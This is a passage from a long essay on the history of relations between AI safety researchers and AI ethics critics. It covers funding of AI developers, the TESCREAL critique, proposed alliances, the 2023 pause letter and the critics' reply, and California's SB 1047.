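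One reader of Grace's essay wrote that movements for inclusion, privacy and digital democracy already opposed the growth of corporate models and did not need to be convinced that AI could cause extinction. Another replied that people who thought the danger was nonsense would campaign for privacy rules rather than a limit on computing power. If so, safety researchers might have lost their friends in the companies by forming an alliance, without getting the policy they wanted. Bender and colleagues' rule on documenting data was a partial exception, since it could have served both aims.

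### Public silence and private contact

The strategic risks of opposing larger models explain why safety researchers kept quiet in public much better than they explain why so few seem to have talked to the critics in private. A researcher at OpenAI could have commented on a draft, as Clark did, or invited Gebru to give a seminar without publicly opposing anyone. Private conversations leave few records, so there may have been more of them than are now known, but a researcher who wanted them and feared only the companies' displeasure had little reason to avoid them.

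If safety researchers stayed silent mainly because they had too much to lose, those with the least to lose should have spoken most freely. MIRI's research depended little on the companies, and an academic at Oxford could criticise Google more safely than a DeepMind employee could. Yet of the two people who wrote forum posts about the firings, one worked at Google. Two people are too few to settle whether dependence on the companies decided who spoke, but they are some evidence against it.

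There is better evidence that some people hid their views for tactical reasons. Leahy and Gabe later talked to safety researchers, investors and politicians about halting progress towards AGI. They found that too many of them said a halt would be excellent but impossible, so they argued for weaker measures and avoided saying anything that might make them look extreme. Someone who reasoned like this in 2021 would have avoided a public fight with Google. However, Leahy and Gabe were campaigning against this habit, and people may call their silence tactical when they were simply uncomfortable.

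Grace also suspected motives of that kind. She thought some people hoped advanced AI would arrive in time to extend their own lives, while others hated to look like Luddites or found it unpleasant to obstruct somebody else's project. A researcher with any of these feelings would find Alexander's arguments convenient, whether or not they were correct.

AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander that borrowed the title of his joke, gave another reason for safety researchers' friendship with the AI companies, which was that safety researchers and AI developers were philosophically close. Both believed that humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AI was the most useful tool for building it, whereas oil companies and environmentalists share no such goal. This might explain the lack of private contact with the ethics critics, who did not share the goal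 of a technological utopia. It also means that some safety researchers who stood by the companies were not giving anything up to keep useful allies, because they agreed with the people there.

### How opinion changed

LessWrong users maintain a list of posts called *Slowing Down AI*. Of its more than 50 entries, none are from 2020 or 2021, and only three, all from 2022, appeared before Grace's essay. Eight are from April 2023, shortly after an open letter called for a six-month pause. People add posts to such lists by hand and may have missed older ones, but the pattern supports Grace's report that the subject had been close to taboo.

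One reader who had been hesitant about a draft of her essay reviewed it roughly a year after it came out, and wrote that slowing AI had since become a much more common goal for the reviewer and many others. A second reviewer recalled suggesting to Eliezer Yudkowsky in July 2021 that people should make dangerous research embarrassing, and Yudkowsky answering that human psychology did not work that way. In April 2023 Yudkowsky published a post titled "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down".

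By 2026 an employee of a leading developer could argue for restraint under his own name. That March, Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, published *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He wrote that if humanity could survive only by slowing down, people who rejected any slowdown were in effect planning to die. He wanted governments to make it illegal for a company to take the next dangerous step before a neutral body had certified it as safe. He also wanted countries to start "building the brakes", by which he meant preparing ways to stop development together, even if they did not use them yet.

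Carlsmith worried most that an international system strong enough to stop AI development might concentrate power dangerously, and that democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian states, a fear Alexander had shared. These concerns had little to do with friends in the laboratories. Limits on computing power would also weaken over time. By one estimate Carlsmith cites, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, so a group with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years if the leader stood still. He thought a pause of a few years was possible and probably worth having, but he rejected the view that safety researchers should give up technical work and campaign only for a halt.

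MIRI had once been secretive about its research, but by 2026 it was publishing openly on how governments could restrain AI development. Its paper *The Closing Window* (2026) examined which changes in AI and world affairs might leave governments unable to do so if they later wanted to.

Some people in the field also wanted help from outside it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, which describes a protest outside Anthropic's office against the AI race, suggested that the field might need a broader base to get what it wanted. The reviewer who had been hesitant about Grace's draft thought it was probably a good idea to ally with people who were angry about lost jobs, copyright or disinformation and cared little about extinction. But the reviewer worried that these allies' arguments would count against most new technology, and that it was hard to work with allies without starting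 to confuse their beliefs with one's own.

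## The ethics critics' view that safety researchers were never allies

Safety researchers who regret their distance from the ethics critics tend to describe the critics as allies they failed to win. Several critics reject that description. They hold that the safety community helped start the race to build larger models, so they don't find it puzzling that the community didn't oppose the race.

In a July 2023 essay, *Talking about a "schism" is ahistorical*, Bender rejected the idea, raised by journalists, of a split between people who feared rogue AI and people who studied the harm AI was already doing. She argued that the two groups had never been one field or shared a set of concerns, and she regarded only the work on present harms as a body of scholarship. She has since argued in her encyclopedia article that "artificial intelligence" does not name a coherent set of technologies.

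She is largely right about the history. The groups grew up around different founders, conferences and funders. Bristow and colleagues call them "two overlapping communities", which allows for people who belonged to both but does not imply that the groups began as one. But groups can become allies without a common origin, as anglers and kayakers might to oppose the same dam. Her point about scholarship is only partly fair, since safety researchers published technical papers as well as unreviewed forum posts.

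Other critics made a more serious accusation. They said that effective altruists funded the companies that built the models, that the safety community took its ideas from a tradition rooted in eugenics, and that warnings of extinction serve as advertising for AI. Each claim could be true without the others.

### Who paid for the companies

Gebru argued in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"* (Wired, November 2022) that effective altruism had influenced what AI researchers worked on and contributed to a race to build harmful systems. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, had just collapsed. He was one of the movement's largest donors, and many people were hearing of effective altruism for the first time.

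In an interview in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Torres said the profit motive explains half or less of why the leading AI companies exist. Google and Microsoft invested to make money, but according to Torres, DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI all came out of a movement that expected general AI to bring either utopia or extinction. Torres also says Yudkowsky played an integral part in getting DeepMind and OpenAI founded and funded. Torres's evidence includes a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Yudkowsky had inspired him and others.

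The companies' histories support part of this account, but they also show where other money came from.

| Developer | Links to the safety community | Other money |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, founded in 2010 | Two founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, spoke that year at a conference organised by MIRI under its earlier name. | Google bought the company in 2014. |
| OpenAI, founded in 2015 | Open Philanthropy committed $30 million in 2017, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. | Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. |
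| Anthropic, founded in 2021 | Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of safety research, led the first investment round of $124 million. Bankman-Fried led the second, of $580 million. | Amazon and Google later invested billions. |
| Google's research division | No comparable link | Google paid, mostly from advertising revenue. |

The claim about money is strongest for Anthropic, but Anthropic did not exist when Gebru left Google. It is weaker for OpenAI, because Microsoft's investment, announced before GPT-3, was 33 times the size of Open Philanthropy's grant. The safety community probably contributed more through people than through grants, since Amodei and others who cared about safety helped write the scaling-laws paper.

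Two of the main models discussed in "Stochastic Parrots", BERT and Switch-C, came from Google's research division. Effective altruists neither founded nor funded that division, which forced Gebru out. The critics can fairly say that the safety community helped launch some of Google's rivals, but that community's money does not explain the models Google was protecting in 2020.

Torres also believes that, without these ideologies, almost nobody would now be talking about general AI. Other critics of the industry think ideas mattered much less. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* describes effective altruism as a thin philosophical veneer on Silicon Valley's "same old impulses". If so, companies would probably have built large language models anyway, because a machine that writes fluently is worth a lot of money. Torres acknowledges that many people at these companies reject the ideologies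 or have never noticed them, and knows some at DeepMind who are critical.

Critics also objected to effective altruism's political spending. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) described the congressional campaign of Carrick Flynn, who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections. A political action committee set up by Bankman-Fried spent $11 million supporting him. The article called the movement's turn toward the long term a conservative project that left decisions to a few technocrats. Spending on this scale gave ethics researchers a reason to see the movement as a powerful competitor for politicians' attention, whether or not it had contributed to GPT-3.

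### Roots in eugenics

Gebru and Torres make the claim about ideas in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday. The acronym stands for seven ideologies. Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. According to the British magazine Prospect, Torres sees the next three as versions of the same idea. Extropians expect technology to bring endless improvement, singularitarians expect superhuman machines to transform the world abruptly, and cosmists hope that intelligent life will spread through space. Rationalists here are the community around LessWrong, whose members try to reason better. The last two ideologies are effective altruism and longtermism.

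Torres invented the acronym because the same people kept appearing under several headings. At an event Truthdig published as *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres gave the example of Bostrom, a founder of longtermism with close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, whose institute had shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Spelling out such connections for every person in the paper was unmanageable. Gebru said at the same event that she was mainly interested in the connection with eugenics.

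Early eugenicists wanted to improve the human population by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres treat transhumanism as part of a second wave of eugenics, which would improve people through new technology. In their account, general AI is a way to create superior beings. They conclude that the racism, sexism and other prejudices that drove the early eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build general AI, and that developers use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. *Whose Safety?* (2026) repeats the argument in a discussion of anti-Black bias and adds that developers design their safety frameworks internally, without consulting the communities that AI affects.

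Much of the critics' account of AI safety's recent origins is uncontroversial. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which argues for bringing the fields together, gives much the same account. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* considers selecting embryos for intelligence as one route to more capable minds. The claim that prejudice is widespread in the field needs different evidence, such as a survey of attitudes, because the writings of leading figures cannot show what most people in the field think.

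An idea's origin also does not show that it is false. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed correlation and regression while promoting eugenics, and researchers now use both methods to measure racial bias in software. Whether people could lose control of an advanced AI depends on how such systems behave, not on who first worried about it. Some people came to the worry from other backgrounds, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who spent their careers in mainstream neural network research.

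An idea's origins can still be a reason to scrutinize it. If people believe something only because their community has passed it down, their agreement is poor evidence that it is true. An inherited idea may also carry unexamined assumptions, for example that intelligence is a single quantity by which to rank people and machines. Someone from a family that eugenicists would have targeted may well distrust a movement that recommends a book about superintelligence with a passage on selecting embryos, even if they find its argument about AI convincing.

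Torres and Jacob Metcalf, an editor of the First Monday issue, told Hendrix that the term "existential risk" misleads the public. The term covers more than extinction. Bostrom also includes the loss of humanity's future prospects, and he counts humans becoming something more than human among those prospects. A future in which people stay roughly as they are could therefore count as a catastrophe. Metcalf said, "For them, existential risk is humans continuing to exist." This is a reasonable complaint about some of the literature, but it poorly describes people who simply fear that AI will kill them and their children. Some of the people most comfortable with machines replacing humanity also oppose the safety community. Google co-founder Larry Page has reportedly dismissed efforts to protect people from AI as "speciesist".

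The label "TESCREAL" is too broad to show whether someone wants to slow AI down. Prospect reports that the investor Marc Andreessen has embraced the term "TESCREAList". In a 2023 manifesto he condemned people who worried about the pace of AI, and he listed "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the ideas he opposed. Yudkowsky, whom the label also covers, wanted to shut AI development down.

Gebru and Torres end their paper by urging researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of one system meant to know everything. Jenna Burrell, the issue's other editor, gave Hendrix the example of AI that only diagnoses disease, which engineers have a much better chance of understanding and controlling. A safety researcher who feared general AI could support this recommendation without accepting any of the paper's historical account.

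### Extinction as advertising

Bender has said that stories about all-powerful machines help companies sell their products. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay from September 2023, similarly criticized "hype" over hypothetical risks. It called these fears "wishful worries", the historian David C. Brock's term for problems that it would be nice to have. It also pointed out that many of the researchers who gave these warnings were still developing AI as fast as they could.

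The claim that AI companies invented the danger to attract customers conflicts with Torres's account of them. Torres thinks DeepMind's founders sincerely expected AI to save or destroy the world and started the company for that reason. A sincere warning can still help sales, and an investor who hears that a product might end the world may conclude that it is worth a great deal.

The timing makes it unlikely that the fear of extinction began as publicity. By the critics' own account, the safety community formed in the early 2000s, when nobody had a large language model to sell. In 2020 its members discussed extinction mostly on specialist forums, where few customers would have read about it.

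OpenAI provides a better example of danger attracting publicity. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2 but held back the full model, saying people might misuse it, and newspapers around the world described it as too dangerous to release. The warning was about fake news and spam, which ethics researchers worried about too. The essay from Schneier's side also describes companies gaining from fear, through rules that start-ups would struggle to afford, but in its example Altman and Mark Zuckerberg justify those rules by pointing to criminals and terrorists.

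The critics still object when people with no commercial interest in AI talk about extinction. In May 2026 Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna devoted an episode of their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, to a panel on "the existential threat of AI" hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders. Bender called the recording "a horrifying artifact". Sanders has spent his career attacking large corporations, so he was almost certainly not trying to promote them. A critic could answer that he was still repeating a story that benefits them.

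### A study of the safety community

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) asked how the safety community develops and sustains itself. They treated it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge, and examined its web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the work as an ethnography based on observing these settings. In a companion study, Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton asked people who worked on alignment what they did every day and how they knew they were making progress.

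Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one community. Its members had spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which regularly brought their ideas into public debate. Ahmed and colleagues show how people join by describing an imaginary student who cares about the ethics of computing. The student reads *Superintelligence* with a campus group, follows the community's forums, takes a job building large language models and spends evenings reading posts on how to make them safer.

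In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that the community was not very big when the research began in 2022, but that philanthropies and technology billionaires funded it well. Recruits came mostly from computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics and philosophy. They read the same few books and quickly built on one another's forum posts. She told Hendrix that some computer science professors had accepted money from Bankman-Fried's fund to take time off teaching, thinking of it as an ordinary grant. She had also seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism.

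These findings suggest a mundane reason why so few safety researchers took up the critics' cause. Someone who enters a field through a fixed reading list and a few websites may never open a paper from FAccT. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly suggests that building their own intellectual world let safety researchers escape academia's baggage but perhaps also made them lose some of its strengths.

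But Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left the AI ethics community out of their study, so they cannot show that safety researchers were more insular than their critics. They also began their study in 2022, when Bankman-Fried's money was making the safety community richer and more visible than it had been when Google fired Gebru and Mitchell.

The ethics critics had close networks of their own. Burrell and Metcalf compiled the First Monday issue, which contains both this study and the TESCREAL paper, from work that had struggled to find a publisher. Earlier reviewers had called some of the papers too negative or too general about people. Metcalf thought those criticisms were mistaken, and he and Burrell had the contributors review one another's papers in what he called an "unusual process" that was meant to be supportive. Sympathetic reviewers can improve a paper but are less likely than hostile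 ones to question its premises.

The study's abstract and introduction received three comments when someone posted them on LessWrong. One reader could not find the main point, the poster explained that the paper was someone else's, and the third comment was about formatting.

### Which side was hostile

Some effective altruists disagree, saying that they were willing to cooperate and the ethics critics attacked them. *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, a post on the EA Forum, said that the critics sometimes seemed like "natural allies". It called the dismissal of Gebru and Mitchell unfair and favored giving them as much support as possible. It then quoted a tweet in which Gebru referred to "longtermism and effective altruism bullshit".

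Effective altruists argued about this at length online in 2023. One participant had seen hostility only from the ethics side toward the safety side, but admitted that the sample was probably biased. They thought Gebru would never view effective altruism positively, and advised anyone who offered to cooperate to be prepared for attacks.

Another participant replied that the exchange looked one-sided only to people who ignored what had come before it. The participant said that safety researchers had worked and socialised with the big laboratories, helped develop general-purpose models, and spread the idea that general AI was coming. They had influenced what companies built far more than ethics researchers had. The critics were responding to that history with words, which seemed unprovoked to people who had not noticed the harm. This was one person's reading of the critics' motives, though it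 closely matches what Gebru and Torres wrote.

The same discussion also showed contempt on the safety side. One participant thought that some of the philosophers who criticised effective altruism probably could not write a simple program and did not know what a transformer (the standard design for a language model) was. Another, who talked regularly to people in both fields, warned ethics colleagues that a few of the most committed safety people would always regard work on justice and bias as a trivial waste of time. Effective altruists were giving each other a similar warning. Someone else objected that people were judging a whole field by a few angry Twitter accounts, and had seen no evidence that most FAccT attendees were hostile.

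Public insults leave much more evidence than private dismissal or not reading another group's work. Participants who tried to recall attacks would therefore tend to remember Gebru's tweets and overlook years in which safety researchers had ignored her field. The testimony supports the view that the ethics critics were more hostile in public, but it does not show which group thought less of the other.

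### When the critics said these things

The critics published most of this case after the events it might explain. By the time Gebru left Google in December 2020, Crawford had called superintelligence a distraction in a 2016 article, and Gebru had said publicly that she was not worried about machines taking over. "Stochastic Parrots" did not attack safety researchers. Torres began to criticise longtermism in magazine essays in 2021, and Gebru's Wired article appeared in late 2022. Bender's essay, the TESCREAL paper and the critics' objections to the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause all came later.

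Safety researchers who stayed quiet in December 2020 cannot have been reacting to accusations that nobody had yet published. Gebru also does not seem to have treated everyone close to AI safety as an opponent at the time, since she reportedly asked Clark, at OpenAI, to comment on her draft. Later hostility may help explain why the groups stayed apart, but it is a poor explanation for the original separation.

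The conditions that the critics described existed before anyone named the ideologies, and could already have kept the two groups apart. Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI in 2017, and safety researchers were working for AI companies and reading Bostrom.

### People who fit neither group

In February 2021, the month Google fired Mitchell, *AI Development for the Public Interest* discussed AI safety as one of several fields concerned with AI's effects on society, without siding with safety researchers or accusing them of anything. It described extinction as the risk that set AI safety apart, but did not judge how likely extinction was. It presented safety researchers as trying to replace the old aim of "optimal" systems with "provably beneficial" ones, and noted that they did not yet have an independent conference.

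Cave connected fears of superintelligence with the history of eugenics four years before Gebru and Torres did. He had already written a paper in 2018 with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge's centre on existential risk, warning that describing AI as a race between countries was itself dangerous. Cave evidently did not think that the troubling history of the idea of intelligence ruled out working with people who feared extinction.

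Ahmed kept meeting people in clothes with effective altruist slogans who told her that they did not agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. Torres joined the ethics critics after ten years in the movement that the acronym TESCREAL describes, and much of Torres's work in those years was on AI safety.

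## The case for an alliance, and what happened when one was tried

Several researchers had argued for cooperation between AI safety and AI ethics before Google forced Gebru out. Some wanted the two groups to share research questions, and others wanted them to support the same policies. From 2023, campaigners tried something like an alliance several times, with very different results.

### Early proposals for cooperation

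Baum, who named the "presentist" and "futurist" factions in 2018, thought they were fighting the wrong opponents. Each faction had some members who cared how AI affected society and others who mainly wanted to build intelligent machines for their own sake. He called these groups "societalists" and "intellectualists" and proposed that the societalists from both factions join forces. He also rewrote Crawford's 2016 complaint about superintelligence. In his version, celebrating AI as a scientific triumph distracted people from both inequality and extinction.

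Baum also noticed that both factions could start from the moral principle that all lives count equally. That principle is an obvious reason to oppose harsher sentences for Black defendants, but someone who extends it to future lives may ignore sentencing and work on preventing extinction instead.

He advised starting with present harms, because AI researchers and governments already took an interest in them. He hoped that a researcher who learned to take responsibility for biased software would keep the habit when the software became more powerful. Likewise, a government that hired experts to deal with today's AI would still have them when it faced stranger systems.

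Baum's categories fit the later dispute over scaling rather badly. OpenAI's staff said they were building AI for everyone's benefit, so many of the people making models larger would have called themselves societalists. Baum mentioned private companies mainly as employers that could outbid governments for experts, and said little about competition between companies.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh called the divide "a mistake" in 2019. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* they argued that people worried about superhuman AI should pay attention to current disputes over privacy and bias, because the resulting policies and working relationships could affect what happened later. Researchers studying present harms could in turn use the other group's forecasts and contingency plans. If they were right, safety researchers had their own reason to care what happened to an ethics team at Google.

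Prunkl and Whittlestone replaced the single line between near-term and long-term research with four questions that researchers could answer separately: how advanced the AI systems were, how far ahead the effects lay, how certain those effects were and how large they might be. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected the long-term effects of systems already in use, such as lasting inequality, and they concentrated on such effects in their own work.

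They also gave an example of the two camps misreading each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had answered Bostrom with a survey in which few experts expected superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. Their actual disagreement was about whether work done now would help.

### Agreement without shared reasons

The month after Gebru left Google, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed in *Bridging the Gap* that the groups make an incompletely theorised agreement, legal scholars' term for settling on a policy without settling why it is right. Governments with incompatible philosophies adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights this way. Stix and Maas thought the method suited urgent practical problems where the underlying disagreement was unlikely to end in time.

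Stix and Maas cited two precedents as encouragement. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on standards for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In the 1950s and 1960s natural and social scientists who opposed missile defences kept to a few concrete aims, won over American officials and Soviet scientists, and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. By contrast, nanotechnology specialists let a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley define their field in 2003, and Stix and Maas think the specialists lost a chance to influence policy.

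These precedents are less encouraging for language models than they look. The biologists at Asilomar were setting rules for their own laboratories. The opponents of missile defence had to persuade two governments, and the United States withdrew from the missile treaty in 2002. In 2021 few people who wanted caution could decide what Google or OpenAI trained next, and several companies were competing.

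Stix and Maas suggested cooperation on military AI, disinformation, surveillance or manipulation, and research that people could misuse. Two people might both want care in publishing a language model, one because of misinformation and the other because open publication could one day release something far more dangerous. On manipulation, Stix and Maas cited the longtermist fear of "value lock-in", in which one generation uses technology to impose its values on all later ones. Bender and colleagues described a smaller version of this worry, "value-lock" in models trained on old text. But Stix and Maas did not propose a limit on training larger models.

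They acknowledged that an agreement of this kind may break when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out the reasoning behind it, and that it may cut short a conversation that would have led both groups to a better policy. They thought the worst outcome would be agreement on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which hides the disagreement without committing anybody to anything.

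Some effective altruists later wanted a political coalition with the ethics critics. In 2023 one urged readers of the EA Forum to join the critics in opposing a handful of AI companies, even if the two groups disagreed about superintelligence. The proposed methods included competition law, copyright suits, protests and newspaper articles. The writer's model was the small coalition that had held back solar geoengineering for about a decade.

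Commenters raised several difficulties. If language models are only parrots, they do less harm, and their benefits may outweigh it. Allies might water down each other's aims, or stop saying true things that their partners would find strange. Another commenter doubted that the geoengineering example applied, because the American and Chinese governments both considered AI essential to their national power.

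The effective altruist who had earlier called the ethics critics natural allies was less hopeful about Gebru herself, and suggested answering her posts mainly for the benefit of other readers. Such replies might have persuaded some of those readers, but they were unlikely to make Gebru an ally.

### A rule that both groups could support

Suppose a legislature in 2021 had considered a rule for any training run that used more computing power than GPT-3's. The rule would have covered DeepMind's Gopher, which used about 1.6 times as much, and Google's PaLM, which used about eight times as much. A company would have had to meet four conditions before starting such a run.

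| Condition | Why an ethics critic might want it | Why a safety researcher might want it | Where they would part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document the training data | To learn whose language is missing and whose work the company took | To work out which dangerous skills a model could pick up | The critic would publish the record. The safety researcher might hide parts that could help a rival. |
| Estimate the energy and money needed | To see who bears the cost | To get early warning of a very large run | The critic might reject a run as wasteful. The safety researcher probably would not. |
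| Test smaller versions for dangers | To find bias, abuse and leaks of private information | To find deception, hacking skills and help with weapons | They would disagree about which failures should stop the run. |
| Get approval from an outside body | To take the decision away from the company | To make it possible to stop | The critic would want seats for the people affected, and the safety researcher for technical experts. |

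The groups would also disagree about systems that the rule left out. The software courts use to predict reoffending needs very little computing power, so the rule would not cover it. An ethics critic would want to cover any system that makes decisions about people, but a safety researcher might worry that inspectors with thousands of small systems to check would miss the one dangerous training run.

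A company could use these differences to split the alliance. It might offer thorough testing for dangers if it could keep its data secret, which would tempt some safety researchers. Or it might offer to publish everything about its data if the outside body lost the power to refuse. An ethics critic who thought the model could only mimic people might accept that.

One effective altruist used an imaginary council to explain the advantage of staying together. If 30 percent of its members care about present harms and 30 percent about extinction, neither group can pass a law alone, but together they have a majority. This assumes that nobody drops out when the groups combine their proposals. If one in six members of each group rejected the other's proposals, the alliance would hold exactly half the seats and lose its majority.

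Whether the rule slowed anything would depend on its wording. If a company could document its data by having people read 10,000 randomly chosen pages for five minutes each, the work would take about 830 hours, or roughly a week for a staff of 20. If the company had to trace the origin of every page, it might need many months or have to use much less text. A law that only required companies to "document training data" could mean either.

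### The pause letter

The best-known attempt to slow AI was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risks. The institute dated the letter 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and gave it to the press the following week.

The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and every important developer had to take part. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside experts would check that developers followed them. The signatories wanted developers to step back from the race towards ever-larger models that nobody could predict,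 but not to halt AI research in general.

The letter also listed policies to develop in parallel. The signatories wanted new regulators, tracking of very large computing facilities, watermarks on AI-generated material, audits, legal liability for harm, and public funding for technical safety research. They also wanted institutions that could cope with the economic and political disruption they expected.

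Safety researchers openly supported the pause letter, whereas few had openly taken part in the dispute over "Stochastic Parrots". Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* named Stuart Russell, a leading safety researcher at Berkeley, and DeepMind engineers among the early signatories. MIT Technology Review's *What's changed since the "pause AI" letter six months ago* (2023) also listed Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed too, although he had long argued that language models lacked any real understanding, so a person could doubt the technology and still want a pause.

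More than 30,000 people had signed by September, and the total later reached 31,810. Anyone could sign through a form on the website, so the figure is better evidence of public support than of expert opinion.

Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not sign the letter. Yudkowsky did not sign either, because he thought it asked for too little.

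### The reply from the critics

The letter opened by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". A footnote listed twelve works. Journalists noticed that "Stochastic Parrots" came first, though only because the list was alphabetical.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended the citation to Reuters. In Pakistan Today's version of the story, he said that citing people meant only "we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. By his own test the citation was a mistake, because Bender and colleagues had argued that language models could harm society but did not think these systems had intelligence that competed with people's.

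On 31 March, Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell answered in a statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations and pointed out that they had raised watermarking themselves in 2021. But they said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations.

| Issue | The pause letter | The critics' reply |
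|---|---|---|
| Larger models | Stop training them for at least six months | The race is a choice driven by profit, and regulation should shape what companies do |
| Machine-made text and images | Add watermarks | Always make clear that a machine made them |
| Training data | No specific demand | Companies must document and disclose it |
| Harm | Make someone legally liable | Hold builders accountable for what their products put out |
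| Work | Prepare for economic disruption | End exploitative labour practices |
| Who decides | Not "unelected tech leaders" | Not academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money either. The people affected should have a say. |

The two sides therefore agreed that companies should not decide alone and should answer for the damage they caused. The critics even objected to the race towards larger models, and complained that the letter offered a choice only about its speed.

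The critics went too far in claiming that the letter addressed none of AI's present harms, since its signatories had asked whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth". But they were right that it omitted discrimination, artists whose work companies had taken, and the workers who filter abusive output. They also called longtermism a dangerous ideology and tied the institute to dreams of enhanced posthumans colonising space, an early form of the TESCREAL argument. Changing the list of policies would not have answered that objection.

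Mitchell also said it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. OpenAI had not disclosed that model's size or the computing power used to train it, so an outsider could not have checked whether a rival had exceeded that limit. Disclosure rules like those the critics wanted would have made a pause easier to enforce.

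Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the letter also cited, told Reuters that she agreed with some of it but disliked how it had used her research, as BusinessWorld reported. She had argued that current uses of AI already posed serious risks. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute wanted regulation of the major companies but feared that exaggerated claims would distract from more pressing concerns, according to the institute's *500 Top Technologists and Elon Musk Demand Immediate Pause of Advanced AI* (2023). The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Semafor quotes, thought the letter made the real problems harder to address.

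In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This time the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed. Sætra and Danaher write that the attention to existential risk outraged some ethics researchers, and they call the list of experts who attacked the two documents "very long". The list includes Gebru, Bender, Safiya Noble, Meredith Whittaker and Deb Raji.

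The institute had not tried to make an incompletely theorised agreement. Its letter stated its theory in the first sentence, so nobody could support the proposals on watermarks and liability without also signing a letter about "powerful digital minds". A shorter letter that asked only for disclosure, liability and outside approval of very large training runs would have been much easier for the critics to accept. Some might still have refused because of the institute's ties to Musk, who had signed the letter and whose foundation was a major donor.

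### What the letter achieved

No leading laboratory announced a pause. Gizmodo (2023) wrote six months later that the letter had been "more like a firing gun" and that Meta and Amazon had put more resources into the race. Musk signed the letter, which was dated about two weeks after he registered a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected companies to stop, because they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

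In April 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. A promise to hold off for six months might therefore have required little change to its plans, but OpenAI did not make one, which left it free to start training whenever it chose.

The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) credited the letter with starting "the global conversation about AI risk". Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) was more cautious, but agreed that the letter had made deep fears about AI more respectable and that voters were expressing them in polls. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made people think about AI regardless of the letter, so nobody can say how much of the change the letter caused.

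### Later campaigns

In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute joined Encode Justice in a letter on "both present harms and emerging threats", which called for three American policies, including licensing. Encode Justice is a youth organisation that began in 2020 by opposing a plan to use risk-scoring software, the ethics field's standard example of biased software, in California's bail system. The best-known ethics critics did not lead this partnership, but it shows that people concerned with biased software could work with people who feared extinction.

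Encode then helped sponsor SB 1047, a California bill that resembled the invented rule's clause on danger tests. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans, test for catastrophic harm and be able to shut a model down. Bengio, Hinton, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women supported it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the most expensive models might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. Goldberg had made much the same complaint about "Stochastic Parrots". A year later Newsom signed a milder law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

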